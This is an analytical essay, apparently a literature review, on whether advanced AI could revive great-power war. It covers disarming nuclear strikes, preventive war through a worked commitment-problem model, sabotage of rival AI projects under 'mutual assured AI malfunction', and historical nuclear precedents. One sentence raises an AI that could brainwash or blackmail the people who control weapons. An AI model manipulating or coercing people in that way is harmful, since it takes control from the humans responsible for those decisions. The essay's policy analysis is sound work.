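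Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim than Fearon, who reports it with general approval. To find hidden weapons, an attacker must combine readings from many kinds of sensors and decide which belong to the same object, which is called sensor fusion. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be impossible to compute, even with quantum computers, because the attacker has too little information and the problem is too complex. The defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

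Computer scientists often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, so intractability alone would not protect a submarine. But an approximate answer is of little use to an attacker who must not miss a single submarine. Geist's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that AI could make a strike safe than against the claim that AI could make it much more effective.

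A believer in superintelligence can object that people already know about all these obstacles, and that something far cleverer might find a way round them. Fearon calls the extreme form of this reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He says that if AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, no policy would protect anyone. His complaint about the debate is reasonable, but it does not prove that a superintelligence would fail.

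Fearon argues more convincingly from missing information, because no amount of intelligence can predict a general's private coin toss. His argument is weakest on the people who control the weapons, and he admits he does not know what a state could do against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail them.

A defender could also lose its protection before its countermeasures were ready. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, whereas Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. However, the attacker would also have to turn its inventions into factories, equipment and trained forces, and it would need nearly all of them working before it could strike with confidence, while only a few of the defender's weapons would need to survive. Fearon's argument seems stronger for a large state with dispersed and well-hidden forces,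 but a state with a small arsenal in known locations has more to fear.

### Attack and defence without nuclear weapons

Conventional superiority would still matter against countries without nuclear weapons, or for disputed territory over which neither side would risk a nuclear war. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, and better surveillance makes them easier to find and hit. If each side feared that the other had secretly penetrated its networks, both would also be less confident in any complicated operation, which could make starting a war less attractive. He sees more danger if only one side has the technology. China, for example, might use AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

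Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives further reasons to doubt quick victories. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist will lose some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a brilliant gamble, but quicker French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. In Ukraine, both sides have used jamming and simple netting against drones. Because equipment losses are heavy, an AI-equipped army could fight only as fast as its factories replaced what it lost.

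Weisiger accepts that drone swarms might overwhelm local defences and that armies without AI would fall further behind, but the victor would still have to govern the conquered country. The United States easily defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He adds that people who suspected AI propaganda might resist an occupier more fiercely.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette 2026), examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence, rather than reducing the question to attack against defence. It advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", which leaves junior officers free to decide how to carry out an order.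 Recommending deception would make little sense if RAND expected AI to leave armies nowhere to hide. No war has been fought between two armies with AGI, so all of this work extrapolates from weaker technology.

### Leaders who expect an easy victory

A war can start because a leader wrongly thinks it will be easy. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often expect new technology to bring them a quick victory. Germany, encouraged by its railways and industry, expected to defeat France quickly in 1914. Hitler sent troops into the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats. American leaders put too much faith in helicopters and bombing in Vietnam and in precision weapons in Iraq, and Putin may have expected Ukraine to fall almost as easily as Crimea had.

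The list includes only wars that happened, so it cannot show how often confident leaders decide against war. The commentary also concedes that quick victories sometimes occur. But the list does show that a bad forecast is enough to start a long war. Weisiger likewise thinks military AI would be destabilising only if leaders believed exaggerated claims about it.

AI could feed such beliefs by giving leaders a clearer picture of the enemy, which Pruet and colleagues point out can encourage adventurism by making victory look achievable. Experts they interviewed also worried that AI would make war politically easier and "riskless warfare" seem normal. Fearon's point about testing can also weaken the case for caution, because an adviser who doubts that a disarming strike would work cannot run a trial to show that it would fail. Fearon still thinks a premeditated attempt is unlikely, since few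 leaders would find the prize worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

RAND researcher Karl P. Mueller adds in the same collection that hubris or a feeling of invincibility is not enough to cause a war. The leader must also decide that attacking is a good idea given the likely consequences. John Mueller's thesis is about an earlier step, whether the leader thinks of war as an option.

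### Whether better returns would bring war back

On John Mueller's premises, making war more profitable would not necessarily revive it. Duelling and slavery ended while they still worked, and a more accurate pistol would not have brought back the duel. Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars, but no German government now considers taking it, even though Luxembourg has a tiny army and is among the richest countries in the world per person. NATO would object to an invasion, but fear of NATO is very unlikely to be the reason for Germany's restraint.

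This argument works well for countries that have stopped thinking about war with each other, but the United States and China have not. Karl P. Mueller notes that the United States spends enormous sums on forces meant to deter China by being able to fight it successfully. Officials who already weigh the likely results of a war would have to consider a technology that changed those results.

The comparison with slavery also has a weakness. Many of the people who voted to abolish slavery owned no slaves, and those who profited from it often fought to keep it, whereas a leader who expects to gain from a war may also be the one who decides whether to start it.

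Such a leader has so far needed other people, which is why Mueller thought war could disappear even though murder has not. AI could remove that need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that a dictator's supporters can now abandon or overthrow him, but would lose this power if AI loyal to him performed the state's key functions. Aschenbrenner similarly imagines a robotic army programmed to obey one person.

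If a government had an automated army, war aversion among soldiers and the public would restrain it much less, however sincere that aversion was. Even Hitler had to work around reluctant generals and a wary public, but a ruler with such an army could ignore both. The threat of nuclear retaliation might still deter that ruler, provided he believed it.

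## Whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI

In a preventive war, a government attacks now because it expects a rival to grow much stronger and fears what the rival will do then. Many German leaders thought this way in 1914, when they expected that within about three years Russia's army would be too strong to beat. Preventive war is a harder challenge to Mueller's thesis than conquest is, because most of his evidence shows people losing their admiration for war, and a government that dreads war can still start one out of fear.

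### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon explained in a 1995 article why they may still fail. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong it may gain by breaking that promise, which no higher authority can enforce. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the canonical example of how a shift in power can cause a war even when both states are fully informed.

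A simplified model shows when a declining state would attack. Suppose two states compete for a prize, such as influence over a region, that yields one unit of value each year. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* today, but only *q* after its rival has grown stronger. War permanently destroys a share *d* of the prize, and the declining state values each year's yield at δ times the previous year's.

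If the state fights now, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ), which is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of what remains of the prize in all future years. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize this year. After that, it can count only on what it could win by fighting from a weaker position, which is worth δ*q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) today. Attacking is therefore better when

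(1 − *d*)(*p* − δ*q*) > 1 − δ

Take *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting now is worth 4 units and waiting is worth at most 1.72, so the state attacks. If war destroys nine-tenths, fighting is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth at most 1.09, so the state waits. With these values, the state attacks when *d* is below about 0.76.

| Assumptions (*p* = 0.5 throughout) | (1 − *d*)(*p* − δ*q*) | 1 − δ | Attack? |
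|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1, δ = 0.9, *d* = 0.2 | 0.328 | 0.1 | Yes |
| *q* = 0.1, δ = 0.9, *d* = 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.1 | No |
| *q* = 0.45, δ = 0.9, *d* = 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.1 | No |
| *q* = 0.1, δ = 0.99, *d* = 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.01 | Yes |

Whether the state attacks depends heavily on the speed of the shift. If its chance of winning drops only from 50 to 45 per cent in a year, it doesn't attack, because its rival can compensate it for a loss that small. AI that spread slowly through the economy would be much less dangerous in this respect than AI that rapidly improved itself.

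At δ = 0.99, a government cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. It attacks even when war would destroy nine-tenths of the prize, because one good year would hardly make up for permanent weakness.

Most importantly, the model leaves out a state that expects to be destroyed. Such a government might accept almost any war that gave it a chance of survival, and no concession this year would dissuade it. The model also assumes that one side wins, which is doubtful if both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. It omits limited attacks, such as a strike on a few data centres, which might have few consequences or might lead to a full war. Finally, it treats the future shift as certain, but a real government would be guessing.

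The model could represent war aversion as an extra penalty for starting a war. In the example where the state attacks with *d* = 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 2.28 units, or more than two years of the entire prize, to prevent the attack. If war were "subrationally unthinkable" in Mueller's sense, leaders would never weigh the gains from attacking against the penalty.

A rising state's aversion to war matters too, because neighbours who trust that aversion have less to fear from the state's growth. When Germany reunified in 1990, Margaret Thatcher and François Mitterrand both worried about its power, but neither considered attacking it. The Soviet Union is a harder test. Its leaders watched their country fall behind in the 1980s and gave up their empire in Eastern Europe, but did not start a war to prevent either. That is good evidence for Mueller, although the Soviet nuclear arsenal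 also meant the country could decline without fear of invasion.

### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They consider how large and fast the expected shift in power is, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. After analysing three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

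A state that already had AGI might be more likely to attack than one about to lose the race, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. The state with AGI would know how valuable AGI was and might have better means of stopping others. The state about to lose would have to attack a strong opponent because of something that might never happen.

The low estimate depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a later version of the paper in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). In that version, the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark says that telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could help them prepare but could also give them a reason to attack.

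In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which is bad for safety but makes preventive war less likely. They also doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

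But their doubts have limits. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war because it would not tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival seemed close to a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. This seems right, so the present calm is weak evidence about how governments would behave later. As AI gets better, fewer officials will be able to dismiss it as fiction.

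IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that more influential figures in China than in the United States doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts would make a Chinese attack less likely even if they were mistaken. Overestimating AI is more dangerous. Kreps and colleagues report that Karl P. Mueller, in the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect, regardless of what the technology can actually do. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, war might break out if one government became convinced that another was about to attempt one.

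AI makes such errors easy. States can use satellites to count missile silos, but they can't count AI capability in the same way, and Rendall and colleagues note that even the tests used to measure it are often unreliable. Rivals could disagree about who was ahead, and both might expect to win. Sarah Kreps concludes that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument depends on transparency at least as much as speed, and competing states have strong reasons to keep secrets. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty could also restrain leaders, who may hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

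### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage each other's AI projects, and they want to use that threat to promote stability. They argue that a superpower would be in danger whether its rival controlled a superintelligence or lost control of it. Each would therefore disable the other's most threatening projects, starting with covert sabotage and going as far as strikes on data centres. The expectation of such attacks should deter states from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

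MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state would have to act before its rival had attacked anyone, in response to research inside a building. It would have to decide which projects counted as a bid for dominance and detect them in time. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a case in which an American project fails to reach superintelligence and barely changes the balance of power, yet Beijing condemns it as a severe escalation.

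Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from similar assumptions but conclude that the race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and if states put their survival first, then racing to build it invites a great-power war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that MAIM started a necessary debate but would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

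The two approaches conflict most directly over resilience. MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. The RAND paper that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would achieve too little to be worth the risk. Frelinger and Karl P. Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever leads the race. Resilience seems the safer choice if fear of a rival's AI is exaggerated, since it doesn't require anyone to attack on a guess. But if one state could gain permanent dominance, resilience would also protect the project that was about to achieve it.

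Covert sabotage would fall far short of major war in John Mueller's sense. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. Rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects for years without contradicting Mueller's thesis. If they kept to sabotage because they found open war unacceptable, that would even support the thesis.

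Sabotage might not stay limited, however. Karl P. Mueller points out that victims may be unable to tell who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination, which weakens any threat to retaliate. They could also retaliate against the wrong country. And if sabotage failed, the attacker would have to choose between giving up and bombing.

Some people in Washington already discuss the second option. In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on competition between America and China by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. At an online event the following week, Stokes said American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that his options included military strikes on Chinese data centres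 and that he acknowledged these could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, replied that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and hit targets in the United States itself. He said he wanted to deter a war rather than start one. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either government would do. But it does count against the idea that war between the two countries has become unthinkable, as it has between France and Germany.

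### What happened with nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it could start operating. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back effectively. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the raid backfired by pushing Saddam Hussein into a much more determined and secret effort to build a bomb.

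Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing three sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. But a second war followed. Arquilla (2026) judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that air power failed in that war even with the help of AI.

The American debate in the 1960s over attacking China's nuclear sites is a closer parallel, because it involved two large powers. John F. Kennedy's administration considered an attack and sounded out Moscow about joint action. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. China tested its first bomb the next month. The advisers kept the option open in case fighting with China broke out for other reasons, so in Mueller's terms the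 war was "rationally unthinkable" at most.

Some American analysts had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, which in the model means *q* would have been only slightly below *p*. Officials who believed the strongest claims about AGI could not expect a rival's AGI to have so small an effect.

The best precedent for Burdette and Demelash's finding is that the United States did not go to war to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. NSC-68, a major government policy paper of 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because bombing alone would probably not make the Soviets surrender. It also gave the moral reason that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. This is unusually direct evidence of war aversion in a discussion of preventive war, although the practical reason supported the same conclusion.

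In the three cases from the 1960s onward, governments attacked countries without nuclear weapons but did not attack a large country that was about to acquire them. No state has launched a major attack on the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, which makes an attack on either country's AI programme considerably less likely. Targets would also be harder to choose. Osirak was a single reactor, whereas several companies in each country train advanced AI, and a model that has been copied elsewhere would survive the destruction of the building where it was trained.

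### Wars that start elsewhere

A great-power war need not begin with a decision about AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how smaller wars might grow into one. It treats the risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail.

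Even a modest change in the last part could matter. For example, if leaders calmed 99 of every 100 such crises and AI reduced that to 98, the risk of a great-power war from this source would double, even if nothing else changed.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that no smaller war turned into a great-power war during the Cold War because Washington and Moscow could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. They could also deny responsibility for their allies' actions. Autonomous weapons could shorten the time to decide and make such denials less believable, while fabricated images and reports could make leaders distrust what they hear. The claim that no smaller war escalated this way leaves out the Korean War, which began between two small states. Kempkey and colleagues do not quantify their estimates, and they accept that AI could also help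 leaders manage crises.

One incident shows how an AI error might start such a crisis. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, cites a CNN report that an American military analyst used a large language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The title probably exaggerates, since leaders in both countries would still have had to turn a clash over one ship into a war. War aversion is most useful at that point, because it gives leaders a reason to accept an explanation and stop escalating.

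### Promising restraint

If fear causes preventive war, a leading state could try to make itself less frightening. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its rivals to believe a promise not to use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They see two main difficulties. The gains from breaking the promise might outweigh any ordinary penalty. American intentions might also change, because a new president took office or because overwhelming power changed the people who held it.

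Public promises are weak evidence of what a state will do. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other countries could punish the United States only if they still had enough power. Patell and Guest discuss stronger measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour, or limiting what the hardware can run. They prefer measures that would make attacking rivals very difficult or impossible, but many of these depend on technology that does not exist.

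Complete reassurance may not be necessary, however. In the example where war destroys a fifth of the prize, suppose the declining state believes that a restrained rival would leave it half the prize every year after the shift. It then attacks only if it thinks the rival is more than about 40 per cent likely to exploit its advantage. The exact figure depends on the assumptions. Patell and Guest also argue that a partial promise could be enough to prevent an attack, because rivals will be unsure whether decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and how it would behave. The promise needs to last only until those rivals catch up or find another way to protect themselves.

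The American government would have to reassure rivals about private companies as well as itself. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as a sign of American state power.
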